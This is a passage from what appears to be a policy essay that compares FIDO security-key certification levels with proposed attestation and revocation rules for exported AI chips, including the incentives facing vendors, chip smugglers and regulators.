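| L1 | 134 | 157 |
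| L2 | 54 | 101 |
| L3 | None found | None found |
| L3+ | None found | 1 |

L2 has grown quickly, but about 60 of the 101 entries are Yubico products, many of them variants of the same key. The only L3+ entry is an Infineon security key. The list is incomplete because vendors don't have to submit their products. Microwaves & RF's *SECORA ID V2 Platform Enables FIDO Level 3+ Secured Authentication* mentions another L3+ product, from Eviden, that doesn't appear at that level in the viewer. Still, after eight years, very few products are certified at the levels that include tests for physical attacks.

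Weak demand is probably a large part of the reason. Many consumer websites don't ask for attestation, because rejecting a customer's key loses them business and almost any FIDO key is better than a password. Where Microsoft's customers enforce attestation, L1 and L3+ keys are both accepted. A vendor that pays for a higher level may therefore gain few sales.

If an export rule required every chip to have a listing at a stated level, vendors would have to pay for the test, submit their data and accept warnings. Every landmark server would also have to apply the same policy. The rule would therefore end optional listing, ignored attestations and most of the variation between policies. But vendors would have little reason to go beyond the required level, so the regulator couldn't start at the equivalent of L1 and expect competition to raise it.

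### An owner who wants the chip to lie

A mandate can't change what a device's owner wants. Someone with a login key wants it to work, reports it if it goes missing and will usually replace it after a warning. The FIDO list can work despite being slow and incomplete partly because these honest users remove many bad devices themselves. But a smuggler wants the chip to give false answers and will keep the vulnerable firmware for as long as possible.

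L3+ testing covers invasive attacks by someone holding the device, so its laboratory methods carry over reasonably well to AI chips. But a chip smuggler has plenty of chips and no deadline, whereas a thief usually has one stolen key and limited time before its owner cancels it.

AI chips also cost far more to replace than login keys. At roughly $50 each, 50,000 keys cost $2.5 million, compared with $1.5 billion for the same number of vendor A's chips. Distrusting a model is awkward even when keys are cheap. In the *MDS Validations during Authentication* discussion, Philipp Junghannß asked what a website should do if all of a user's keys came from the model it had just invalidated. The owner of a data centre full of one vendor's accelerators would have the same problem and would lobby hard against a revocation.

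The regulator could make warnings easier to issue by having steps short of revocation. If someone can extract a chip's device key in a laboratory, the regulator could require monthly inspections and stop new exports while letting honest owners keep using the chips they have. The rule should set out these steps before the first export. Otherwise officials would have to choose between shutting down a billion-dollar data centre and leaving the entry unchanged, and they would probably leave it unchanged.
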